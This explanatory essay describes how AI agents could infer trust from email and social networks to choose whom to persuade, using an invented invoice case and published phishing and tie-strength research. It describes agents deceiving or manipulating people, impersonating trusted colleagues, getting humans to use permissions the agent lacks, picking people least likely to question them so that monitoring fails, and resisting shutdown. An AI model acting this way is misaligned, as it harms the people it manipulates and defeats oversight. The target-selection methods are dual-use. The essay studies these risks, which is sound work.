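# How AI agents could use relationship graphs to choose whom to persuade

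## What it means to choose people by whom they trust

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code. Some goals require a person to approve a payment, grant access or share information, so the agent has to decide whom to ask. One way to decide is to work out who trusts whom and start with people who already trust someone whose name would make the request more persuasive.

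In an invented example, a supplier uses an agent to collect unpaid invoices, and a customer company has not approved one for 40,000 euros. Either of two employees there, Ruth or Owen, can approve it. Owen phones the sender whenever a request looks unusual. Ruth is careful too, but the agent learns from past correspondence that she rarely questions anything from a director named Bakker. The agent can now write to Ruth instead of Owen and mention Bakker in the request.

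Ruth is the recipient, the person the agent approaches with a request. Bakker is the trusted person, whose standing with others makes a request more likely to succeed. A relationship graph of the company would show employees as points, with lines joining those who deal with each other. The lines can have a strength, which shows how close two people are, and a direction. Direction matters here because Ruth trusts Bakker, who may not trust her and may hardly know who she is.

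A chatbot could have advised a human debt collector to try Ruth first, but an agent can write to her itself, wait for the answer and turn to Owen if she refuses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability to directly affect the surroundings and connected systems as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

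Trust transfer happens when a recipient extends some of their trust in one person to a stranger or a message. Researchers on business and the web used the term long before language models. *Links Are Everywhere* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) treats trust as how far someone sees another party as honest, competent, benevolent and reliable. Trust transfers when these beliefs about one party affect beliefs about another because the person perceives an association between the two, whether or not it is real. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) had argued that trust passes along a hyperlink from a trusted organisation to an unknown one when visitors think that the two interact and resemble each other.

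In a pilot with 52 people, Stewart and Malaga showed participants a link to a travel company either alone, in a list of well-known companies or in a list of invented ones. For a company nobody knew, the mean trust score was 48.9 alone, 53.6 among the well-known companies and 45.6 among the invented ones. The kind of list had a significant effect overall, but no two of these scores differed significantly when compared directly. For a company people already knew, there was no significant effect. This evidence is thin and concerns firms rather than colleagues, but it suggests that an association can lower trust as well as raise it. An agent that named Bakker to someone who dislikes him might therefore do worse than one that named nobody.

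Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their own or their organisation's interests. Hacking, by contrast, exploits technical flaws. The definition of social engineering in *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) includes getting people to grant unauthorised access as well as to reveal secrets. The targets discussed here are people, but attackers can use similar methods on AI agents. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on agents as well as those that agents can launch.

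### Five steps from data to action

The whole process has five steps, which the invoice case shows in order.

1. Get data about people. The agent has past correspondence with the customer, and perhaps a public list of its staff.
2. Infer ties and trust. From the data it concludes that Ruth defers to Bakker, which may be wrong.
3. Select recipients. It picks Ruth over Owen.
4. Make contact. It sends a request that draws on Bakker's standing.
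5. Obtain the action. Ruth approves the payment. A friendly reply without an approval would leave the agent where it started.

Accounts of social engineering usually divide it into broader stages. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) lists information gathering, trust building and exploitation, without making the choice of recipient a separate stage. An ordinary fraudster might spend weeks becoming credible to Ruth, but an agent that uses Bakker's name tries to skip most of that work by relying on trust that already exists.

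Each step can fail. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Three independent attempts on different recipients would then have about a 70% chance of at least one success. Assuming independence overstates the agent's chances, however, because one mistaken inference can spoil several attempts at once, and a recipient who becomes suspicious may warn the others.

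### Whom to ask and what to say

Target selection means deciding whom to approach, and an agent can do it without changing its message. Tailoring would mean rewriting the request to suit Ruth's interests or temperament. Criminals combine the two in spear phishing, where they send a deceptive message tailored to a particular person or small group. Mass persuasion uses arguments to try to shift what hundreds or millions of people believe on average, but that average hardly matters when a payment needs only one approval.

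The evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites two contrasting findings. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of about 3 percentage points in some studies and little or none in others.

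Choosing whom to ask could have a large effect even if tailoring the message has a small one. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms and measured how far a conversation with a model changed their beliefs and behaviour. The study did not select participants by whom they trusted. If Ruth would approve six in ten requests of a certain kind and Owen one in ten, asking Ruth instead of Owen would raise the chance of approval by 50 percentage points with identical wording. Experiments on wording cannot show whether real workplaces contain gaps that large.

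An agent that needs to persuade only Ruth also doesn't have to find a wider audience. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of an audience often costs more than producing it, and that investigations by AI companies found little evidence that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence operations.

### Three forms of trust transfer

After picking Ruth, the agent could impersonate Bakker, and she would trust the message because she believed it came from him. Security researchers use the term "pretexting" for using an assumed identity to obtain confidential information. AI has made some versions of this easier. For example, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes criminals who clone the voice of a victim's loved one to make an urgent request for money.

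The agent could also write openly on the supplier's behalf and falsely claim that Bakker has endorsed the payment. Ruth then knows that a stranger is writing, but she is wrong about what Bakker has said. This form fits the academic definition of trust transfer most closely, since it involves two parties and an association between them that exists only in Ruth's mind.

The agent could instead get Bakker's real endorsement first, by persuading him that the invoice is in order and asking him to forward the request or let the agent mention his support. This takes longer because the agent has to persuade Bakker too, and he may say no.

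If Ruth calls Bakker on a number she already has, she will discover an impersonation or a false claim of his endorsement. If the endorsement is real, he will confirm it, and she will become more confident. But if the agent has misled Bakker about the invoice, that confidence is misplaced, and only checking the invoice itself would help.

### Referral and manipulation

Ordinary introductions also rest on real endorsements. A job applicant names a referee, and a salesperson asks a satisfied customer to recommend them to a friend. Ruth has good reason to give weight to Bakker's referral if he knows the matter and puts his reputation behind it. An agent that gets his honest support for a valid invoice and tells Ruth about it has done what a competent accounts clerk would do.

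Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each treats the recipient's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that the recipient can weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the recipient's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception as a type of manipulation, but consider coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, a separate category.

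The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. They treat it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden; as trickery; or as pressure short of coercion. Impersonation and false endorsement clearly count as trickery, since both give Ruth a false belief. Pressure can be manipulative even when everything the agent says is true. Suppose Bakker really does support the payment, and the agent lets Ruth understand that questions would annoy him. Ruth would then be approving the payment to keep a director happy. The encyclopedia recounts a similar case from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it because refusing would upset the doctor.

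The idea of manipulation as hidden influence is harder to apply. Suppose Bakker's support is real and nobody presses Ruth, but the agent wrote to her because she does not check, and did not tell her so. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts influence as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it came about. This suggests asking whether Ruth would still approve the invoice if she knew why the agent had written to her and not to Owen. If she would check it first, the agent was relying on her ignorance.

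No single definition of manipulation covers every case. One that requires secrecy leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are done openly, and one that requires pressure leaves out plain misdirection. Some philosophers therefore accept an "either/or" definition, although it doesn't explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common. That limitation seems acceptable for practical purposes. A use of trust is manipulative if it depends on a false belief, on pressure in place of reasons, or on the recipient's not knowing why the agent picked them.

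Somebody has to receive the request first, so an operator might object that no choice of recipient is neutral. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes in how people encounter a choice, similarly argue that every choice has to be presented somehow. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but a man still does wrong if he uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door and make the rival late for the interview.

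The invoice may be genuine, in which case the customer owes the money anyway. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, a manipulative attempt wrongs Ruth even if she refuses or the payment turns out to be right. The EU's AI Act is based mainly on outcomes, because Article 5 prohibits such practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

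### Where the behaviour comes from

Ruth cannot tell from the message why the agent sent it. A criminal may have directed the agent. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who instruct a language model to infer personal attributes from public posts, or who use one to run large and highly personalised social engineering campaigns. In such cases, the criminal chooses the aim and the method, and the agent does the work quickly.

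In the invoice case, the supplier operating the agent set a legitimate goal and the agent chose the means. Nobody mentioned Bakker. The same can happen in real cases. The *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent under test in July 2026 that used fake identities to press a software maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification for a goal that only approximates what the person wants. "Get the invoice paid" leaves out "by honest means", which a human clerk would have taken for granted.

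An agent may also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim its trainers never intended, and they had no way to notice this during training. The line between an unintended aim and a badly specified goal is not sharp, because an agent might resist shutdown only to finish a legitimate task.

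Goals that nobody gave an AI system matter most for catastrophic risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that power and resources are useful for a wide range of goals, so a system with almost any misaligned goal would have some reason to seek them. Developers and operators can limit what an agent may do directly. Bengio and colleagues list access (the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (the specific actions it is authorised to take) among the conditions that shape the risk of losing control of AI. Loss of control here means that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

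People also have access and permissions that they can lend to an agent. An agent that is allowed to send email but not to open a cloud computing account can ask an authorized administrator to open one. A list of the agent's own permissions therefore understates what it can do, because it leaves out what the agent can persuade people to do for it. Bengio and colleagues list both persuasion and the ability to infer people's beliefs and desires among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

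An agent would need far more than one favour to cause a catastrophe. An approved payment or a borrowed password does not put it beyond control, and every further request gives another person the chance to notice something odd. Experts disagree about the scenario. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An agent that was good at choosing people by whom they trust could make monitoring less effective, because it would take its requests to the people least likely to question them.

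## How ties and trust are inferred from data, and how often the inference is wrong

The agent in the invoice case wrote to Ruth because it had concluded that she rarely questions Bakker. It inferred this from traces, the records people leave when they deal with one another. Traces usually show contact much more clearly than trust. The agent has to work out who knows whom and how well, and then who would act on whose word. Researchers have decades of results on closeness, some quite accurate, but they know much less about predicting whose word a particular person will act on.

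### What an outsider can see

Many traces of relationships are public. A professional profile names an employer and often some colleagues, a scientific paper lists the people who wrote it, and an organisation chart shows who reports to whom. Gathering and analysing such public information is called open-source intelligence (OSINT). Heiding and colleagues have used language models to automate it and profile the recipients of test phishing emails.

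An outsider has to infer ties from records such as co-authored papers and organisation charts, and most of these records can be read in more than one way. Two people who wrote a paper together may share an office, or they may have never met because the paper had 300 authors. An organisation chart that places Ruth below Bakker doesn't show whether she listens to him.

Language models are good at the logical part of this work. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on short texts, such as family trees and age comparisons, that stated two relationships among three people or things. The models were asked about another relationship that followed from those two, and in most settings the larger models answered reliably. If an organization chart shows that Ruth reports to a finance manager who reports to Bakker, such a model can work out that Bakker is her manager's manager.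 But even a model with better logic could not work out from the chart whether Ruth listens to Bakker.

How much an action reveals about a relationship also depends on the circumstances. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses the example of two people who share a burrito at a food truck. An observer might take this as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the truck had almost run out of food, because sharing may have been the only way for both to eat. Much contact at work is also due to circumstances. Ruth and Bakker, for example, may meet every Monday only because their jobs require it.

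### What an inbox adds

Many AI office assistants need access to email, a calendar and contacts for ordinary work such as sorting messages and arranging meetings. Unless someone restricts that access, the assistant can see directly whether two people correspond, who wrote first, who answered and how quickly. The calendar shows whether a meeting had two people or forty, and the text of the messages shows how people respond to requests.

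*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), which simulates email networks and phishing within them, uses a language model to profile employees from their messages. The profiles cover whether a person can approve requests, how promptly they reply and whom they deal with regularly, most of which an outsider would have to guess.

An inbox still shows only one person's correspondence. Bakker's assistant can read everything Ruth writes to Bakker, but it can read what she writes to Owen only if one of them copies Bakker in. The agent in the invoice case had more access than an outsider but less than Bakker's assistant. It had the supplier's correspondence with the customer, including any messages in which Ruth and Bakker both took part, but none of the customer's internal email.

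Email also leaves out telephone calls and conversations in the corridor. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) compared messages from Enron, the American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed, with a model by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In the model, people's contacts form circles, from a few intimates to many acquaintances. The inner circles at Enron were roughly the sizes the model predicts, but people wrote to those in them less often than expected. The differences in how often people emailed their closer and more distant contacts were therefore smaller, so counting messages would make it harder to tell a close colleague from a regular one.

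### Measuring closeness

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard description of tie strength as a combination of the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other, and the services they exchange. He also predicted that the stronger a tie is, the larger the share of contacts the two people have in common. If so, a computer can estimate how close two people are from their shared contacts alone.

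Weak ties are more useful than strong ones for some purposes. Granovetter argued that a rumour travels further and reaches more people when it passes between acquaintances, because close friends tend to share friends and so keep repeating it to people who have already heard it. An agent looking for a route into an unfamiliar company might therefore find one through an acquaintance, although an acquaintance's name may be less persuasive there.

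Counting shared contacts gives each one equal weight, but sharing a contact who knows almost everyone, such as a receptionist, is weak evidence of a tie between two people. *Friends and Neighbors on the Web* (2003), by Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, dealt with a similar problem by giving more weight to things that few people share. Applied to contacts, their formula adds 1/log(*k*) to a pair's score for each contact they share, where *k* is the number of people that contact knows. With natural logarithms, a shared contact who knows 5 people adds 0.62, while one who knows 500 adds 0.16.

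Scores like this are useful for link prediction. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2007) defines the task as using a current snapshot of a network to predict which new ties will appear by some later date. A good prediction indicates that two people will probably come into contact, but not how close they will become.

Researchers need people's own accounts of their relationships to test closeness directly. In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009), Gilbert and Karahalios asked 35 people, mainly students and staff at the University of Illinois, to rate 2,184 of their Facebook friendships. They fitted a statistical model to predict these ratings from more than 70 variables, including the number of words exchanged, mutual friends and the days since the last contact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimates were off by about 0.1 on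 average, and the model sorted friendships into strong and weak with 87.2% accuracy.

That figure is probably somewhat optimistic for new people, because Gilbert and Karahalios measured it on the same friendships they had used to fit the model. They also drew the line between strong and weak ties at the average, and picking out a handful of very close friends would be harder.

Interviews with participants about the worst errors showed that some relationships had left few traces on Facebook. One participant rated a friend at 0.96, but the model's estimate was 0.47 because the two mostly used email, telephone and instant messages. Another participant gave 0 to someone he barely knew from school, whom the model had put at 0.44 because the two had a few dozen friends in common.

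Colleagues and classmates often form clusters in which nearly everyone knows everyone else, so Bakker could share more contacts with an ordinary colleague than with his wife. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, looked for a measure that would not rank such a colleague above a spouse. They took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner, hid the partner's identity and tried to find that person among the user's friends. Each user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time. Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends was right 24.7% of the time.

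Their alternative, dispersion, is high when two people's mutual friends do not know one another. It counts the pairs of mutual friends who have no direct link and share no friend in the user's network other than the two people themselves. Suppose Bakker and a colleague share six contacts who all know each other. None of the 15 pairs they form counts, so the dispersion is 0. If Bakker and his wife share only four contacts, each from a separate part of their lives, all six pairs count, so the dispersion is 6. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives 0 for the colleague and 1.5 for his wife.

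Choosing the friend who scored highest on this measure found the partner 48.0% of the time, and a refined version of the measure reached 50.6%. Backstrom and Kleinberg reached 70.5% by combining the shape of the network with messages, photographs, profile views and other interactions.

All these users had said they had a partner. Working out whether someone had a partner at all was much harder. The best method was right 68.3% of the time, while answering "yes" for everyone would have been right 59.8% of the time. An agent looking for someone who defers to Bakker faces this harder problem, because there may be nobody who does.

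### Reading relationships from conversation

Language models can examine what people say to each other as well as how often they are in touch. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 607 recorded conversations, 72.7% of them between people who already knew each other. Working from transcripts, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished familiar pairs from strangers 67.7% of the time, which is less accurate than answering "familiar" every time. On a measure that gives both groups equal weight, however, the model scored 60.4%, compared with about 42% for always answering "familiar".

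The type of relationship was harder to identify. GPT-5 mini got it right for 42.6% of the familiar pairs, but 62% of those pairs were friends, so answering "friends" every time would have scored higher. It recognised only 2 of the 15 pairs of coworkers. Making several copies of the model compete to give the best answer raised its accuracy to 46.0%. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting identified 25.5% of the relationships correctly.

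Human readers also found the task difficult. On a sample of 50 transcripts, they identified the type of relationship 29.6% of the time, compared with 48.7% for GPT-5 mini, and often disagreed with one another.

In a free conversation, the topic can reveal a relationship, such as when friends mention a holiday they took together. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these clues by using 20-second clips in which every pair discussed the same type of "would you rather" question. Half of the 96 pairs already knew each other. The best of 26 models was right 56.2% of the time from text alone, which is not clearly better than guessing, and individual people averaged 49.9%. With sound, the best model reached 66.7%. The way people talk therefore contains information that transcripts and emails leave out.

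Neither experiment used workplace email, and years of correspondence contain far more evidence than a short clip. Newer models may also do better. Still, the results suggest that a brief, polite exchange reveals very little about how well two people know each other.

An agent can misjudge a relationship, even from a long correspondence, if it confuses the mood of the messages with how well the people get on. Ruth and Owen may exchange furious emails about a late delivery and still get on very well. Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to identify praise and attacks aimed at the person addressed, whatever the topic, in *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction*. The best model made 36 errors on 298 comments (about 12%) in the praise test and 54 on 340 (about 16%) in the attack test. Some of the errors reflect real ambiguity.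 Seven people judged each comment for praise, and all seven agreed on only about a fifth of the comments. Bombino and colleagues have not yet tested how well such labels, added up over many messages, predict whether a relationship is good or bad.

A graph built from text will also have gaps. For *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues asked people to check the relations that two language models had extracted from sentences. People accepted most of them but added many that the models had missed. In socially rich passages, the models were less likely than people to draw conclusions from what the text only implied. A missing line in a relationship graph is therefore weak evidence that two people have no tie.

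### Why closeness is not trust

Gilbert and Karahalios describe strong ties as the people you really trust. They suggest that a politician could win new supporters by approaching people close to an existing supporter, which is a form of target selection. But their data suggest that tie strength is an imperfect measure of trust. They asked participants how strong each friendship was, how they would feel asking the friend for a loan of at least 100 dollars, and how helpful the friend would be if they were looking for a job. Strength had a correlation of 0.69 with the loan answers and 0.45 with the job answers. Squaring these figures shows that strength accounts for about 48% of the variation in the loan answers and 20% in the job answers. The loan question also measured only how comfortable participants felt about asking, not whether the friend would lend the money.

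Two people may also trust each other to different degrees. One participant, who had worked as a teaching assistant, rated their trust in a professor at 0.85, partly because the professor remembered their name and stopped to chat. The model had estimated 0.41. The study didn't ask the professor, who might well have given a different rating.

Suppose Bakker works in an office of six people, and an agent has a year of the office's email. These invented figures show his dealings with the other five.

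| Colleague | Messages to and from Bakker | Requests from Bakker | Requests the colleague questioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pia, his assistant | 1,600 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| Milan, sales | 700 | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Owen, accounts | 520 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Sanne, legal | 300 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Ruth, accounts | 110 | 20 | 1 (5%) |

Pia has by far the most contact with Bakker, but she questions about a third of his requests, perhaps because she knows how often he gets dates wrong. Ruth has the least contact with him and almost never questions him. An agent that ranked people by number of messages would put Ruth last.

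The final column is better evidence, but the agent could still misread it. With only 20 requests, a single question is statistically compatible with a true questioning rate of about 25%. Ruth may also check payments by telephone, which the email would not show. Or perhaps Bakker has sent her only routine requests that nobody would question, in which case her record is weak evidence of how she would treat an unexpected one for 40,000 euros.

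Wording also gives some clues about who defers to whom. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Shape of Power*, cite earlier findings that people with less power tend to mirror the language of those with more, and that powerful people tend to be less polite. They also cite researchers who inferred Enron's hierarchy from the language of its emails. In their own study, they compared several models' labels for 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films with labels from native speakers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the native speakers on the broad category of relationship was 0.82 for the French scenes and 0.92 for the Arabic ones, where 1 is perfect. Its agreement on the difference in power between the characters was only 0.32 for the French scenes and 0.23 for the Arabic ones. People also found power difficult to judge, and the French annotators' agreement with one another was 0.57.

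Film dialogue differs from office email, and people can have power over someone who doesn't trust them. Ruth might do what Bakker says because she respects his judgement or because she fears for her job. Either motive could get the invoice approved, but a method that looks for signs of warmth would detect only the first.

Trust also depends on the subject. Ruth may accept Bakker's word that the company owes a supplier money but refuse to install software he recommends. A single line from Ruth to Bakker in a relationship graph would hide this difference. A separate line for each subject would be more accurate, but the agent would have less evidence for each one.

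### Whether trust passes along a chain

Trust is not transitive, meaning that it does not always pass along a chain as "is taller than" does. If Ruth trusts Bakker and Bakker trusts Pia, Ruth may still not trust Pia. Bakker may trust Pia only with his diary, and Ruth may respect his judgement of invoices but not of people.

Ruth can nevertheless end up relying on Pia without deciding to. Christianson and Harbison, in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, use the term "unintensional transitivity" for cases where one party can effectively add to another's assumptions about whom or what to trust. If Bakker lets Pia send email from his account, Ruth relies on Pia whenever she acts on a message from that address. If he gives an AI agent the same access, she relies on the agent. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, calls involuntary transitivity "corrosive" because it prevents people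 from controlling the risks they face, or even knowing about them. On this view, people are better off when they have to trust less.

Trust does not always pass along a chain, but chains can still help predict it. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) tested this with data from Epinions, a product review website where users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The network had about 132,000 people and 841,000 judgements, 85% of them positive. They hid one judgement at a time and tried to predict it from the others.

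They combined four rules, which the people in Bakker's office can illustrate:

- Ruth trusts Bakker and Bakker trusts Pia, so Ruth may trust Pia.
- Ruth and Owen both trust Bakker, and Owen also trusts Sanne, so Ruth may trust Sanne.
- Ruth trusts Bakker, so Bakker may trust Ruth.
- Ruth trusts Bakker, and Bakker and Sanne both trust Milan, so Ruth may trust Sanne.

Let *B* be a table of numbers (a matrix) in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if person *i* trusts person *j*, and 0 if there is no known trust. Multiplying *B* by itself counts the two-step chains from each person to every other. *B*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the direction of trust. The most successful version combined the rules, in the order above, as

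*C* = 0.4*B* + 0.4*B*ᵀ*B* + 0.1*B*ᵀ + 0.1*BB*ᵀ.

Applying *C* repeatedly carries the inference further through the network. Guha and colleagues then converted the resulting scores into predictions of trust or distrust.

The best method was wrong in 6.4% of cases, while predicting "trust" every time would have been wrong in about 15%. On a set with equal numbers of trusting and distrusting judgements, the method was wrong in 14.7% of cases, compared with 50% for always predicting "trust". Guha and colleagues picked this method from 81 variants using the same test data, so its error rates may be slightly too low. The second rule, which relies on people who trust some of the same individuals, did about as well on its own as direct chains, which the researchers had expected to work best.

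Information about distrust helped too. The best version ignored the opinions of anyone a user distrusted and did not extend distrust any further. Longer chains of distrust are hard to interpret. If Ruth distrusts Milan and Milan distrusts Sanne, Ruth might think better of Sanne, or she might suspect that Sanne is even worse than Milan.

Epinions gave the researchers a large number of explicit statements about who trusts whom, which an office rarely provides. The statements also concerned a fairly narrow subject, the quality of people's reviews. An agent working from an inbox would first have to infer each direct tie, and any mistakes would then spread along the chains of trust.

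### How often a flagged person is the right one

Suppose Bakker has 200 contacts, 10 of whom trust him strongly. A method for finding those 10 identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust Bakker strongly | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Do not | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 people the method flags (30%) trust Bakker strongly. The 19 flagged wrongly outnumber them because the small error rate applies to the much larger group of contacts who do not trust Bakker strongly. The method classifies 89.5% of the contacts correctly, but flagging nobody would classify 95% correctly and be of no use.

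The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of contacts who trust Bakker strongly. If 100 of the 200 did, the same method would flag 80 of them and 10 others, and 89% of its flags would be right. Many experiments, including *FriendBench*, use equal numbers of each kind of case. This makes methods easier to compare, but it also makes a flag look more reliable than it would be when the people being sought are rare.

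The assumed error rates are not especially pessimistic. In *FriendBench*, the best model with sound recognised 39.6% of familiar pairs and mistook about 6% of pairs of strangers for familiar ones. At those rates, a search for 10 people among 200 would find about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 12 others. *FriendBench* tested whether models could tell if people had met, which should be easier than detecting strong trust.

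A list that is 30% right could still be valuable to an agent. A contact chosen at random would be right only 5% of the time, so choosing from the list is about six times as likely to succeed. An agent that needs a single approval also doesn't have to find most of the people who trust Bakker. A stricter method that found only 5 of the 10 but wrongly flagged just 2% of the rest would flag about 9 people, and more than half of them would trust Bakker.

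A second source of evidence can also help. If the agent applied another test with the same error rates to the 27 people, about 6 of the 8 correct choices and 2 of the 19 mistaken ones would pass, so roughly 77% of those remaining would be right. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Two tests based on the same inbox would often make the same mistakes, since neither could detect that Ruth checks payments by telephone.

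The earlier illustration gave each of the five steps from data to action an 80% chance of success, which made the chance for the whole chain about 33%. If the chance of inferring trust correctly is 30% and the other steps are unchanged, the total falls to about 12%. The real figure could be higher, because someone who does not particularly trust Bakker may still approve a routine invoice. It could also be lower if the agent picks someone like Owen, who phones Bakker and then warns Ruth.

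## Whether people comply more when a request seems to come through someone they know

Correctly working out that Ruth trusts Bakker helps an agent only if that trust changes how she responds to a request with his name on it. Researchers have tested this with harmless phishing messages, which imitate a trustworthy sender to get a click or a password. The clearest result comes from a 2005 experiment in which the messages seemed to come from a friend. Evidence on mutual friends and real endorsements is less direct, and a 2026 comparison of workplace relationships used language models in place of people.

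### An email that seems to come from a friend

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. The researchers collected lists of friends from social network sites and kept the people they could find in the university's address book. Each student in the main group received an email that seemed to come from a friend, while a control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address. A link in the email led to a page outside the university's website that asked for a university username and password. The university's login system checked each password, so the researchers could count successes without storing passwords.

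Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid username and password. In the control group, 15 of 94 (16%) did. The control group was small, but its 95% confidence interval of 9% to 23% is far below the friend group's 68% to 76%.

The students who gave their passwords had missed several warning signs, including the wrong web address at the top of the page. After logging in, they saw a message that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Some came back and entered their details more than 80 times. About 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours, so a warning that took a day to circulate would have been too late for most of these students.

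A friend's name worked better on some students than on others. Among science students, 77 of 96 gave a password when the email seemed to come from a friend, compared with none of the 17 in the control group. Technology students were the least likely to comply in the friend group, at 36%. Men complied 53% of the time when the apparent friend was a man and 68% when the friend was a woman, while women complied more than three-quarters of the time in both cases. Jagatic and colleagues did not measure how close the friends were, so their results cannot show whether a best friend's name works better than an acquaintance's.

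The experiment varied the apparent sender of the request, not the recipient, so it does not show whether Ruth is a better target than Owen. It does show how useful one of Ruth's friendships could be to someone who has already decided to write to her.

The 72% figure is probably too high for people in general. The researchers chose students by how much they had disclosed about themselves online, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. People who publish a lot about their friendships may also be more used to unexpected messages from friends. In 2005, many participants did not know how easy it is to fake a sender's address, and some were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

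The students had also listed their friends themselves, whereas an agent would often have to guess who knew whom. Suppose its list of friends was only 30% right, like the list of people who trust Bakker in the earlier example. If right guesses succeeded 72% of the time and wrong ones 16%, the overall rate would be about 33%. It could be even lower, because an email from someone wrongly listed as a friend might seem odder than one from a stranger.

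A third group was meant to test whether several friends are more persuasive than one. Its members should have received a message that a well-connected friend had forwarded from a group of friends. Because of a coding error, the message went instead to its supposed author, with someone else's name in it. Even so, 139 of 260 people (53%) gave their passwords. Since nobody received the intended message, this result is little evidence about the influence of groups of friends. The published version of *Social Phishing* (2007) reports that 921 students received phishing messages, but that total includes this group, and the 72% and 16% figures come from only 581 of them.

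The Indiana experiment tested only impersonation, so it doesn't show how much of the 56-point gap would remain if an agent wrote openly on a supplier's behalf and only mentioned Bakker's support.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of impersonation. Some recipients contacted the friend whose name was on the email, and some of those friends then changed their passwords because they thought a virus had infected their computers. The researchers had used the names of 810 people as senders.

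### When nobody knows the sender

The 16% success rate for strangers at Indiana depended on the message and the setting. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent 1,255 people, mostly students, a link to pictures from a New Year's Eve party. The sender was an invented person with a common German name, such as Sabrina Müller. The link was clicked by 20% of those who received the message by email and 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook.

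In an earlier study with a similar message, Benenson and other colleagues found the reverse, with 56% clicking by email and 38% on Facebook. That message greeted people by first name, which Benenson and colleagues suspect explains the higher rate by email. They did not test this separately, and the two studies also differed in timing and participants. Both studies counted a click as a success, which is a smaller step than handing over a password, so the 56% does not show that a stranger who knows someone's first name is nearly as persuasive as a friend.

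The follow-up survey is more informative about trust. Among 117 people who said they had clicked, 19 (16%) thought they knew or might know the sender. One of them happened to have a friend called Sabrina. More people mentioned curiosity (34%) or said the message fitted their situation (27%), for example because they were expecting pictures from a party. Evidently, people can click for reasons other than trust in the sender.

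Of the 502 people who explained why they did not click, 254 (51%) said they did not know the sender, and almost as many said they suspected fraud. Only three mentioned that messages from people they know can also be dangerous. A familiar name would therefore have removed the most common reason they gave for not clicking. These are people's own explanations, and Benenson and colleagues acknowledge that the real causes of a quick decision may be different.

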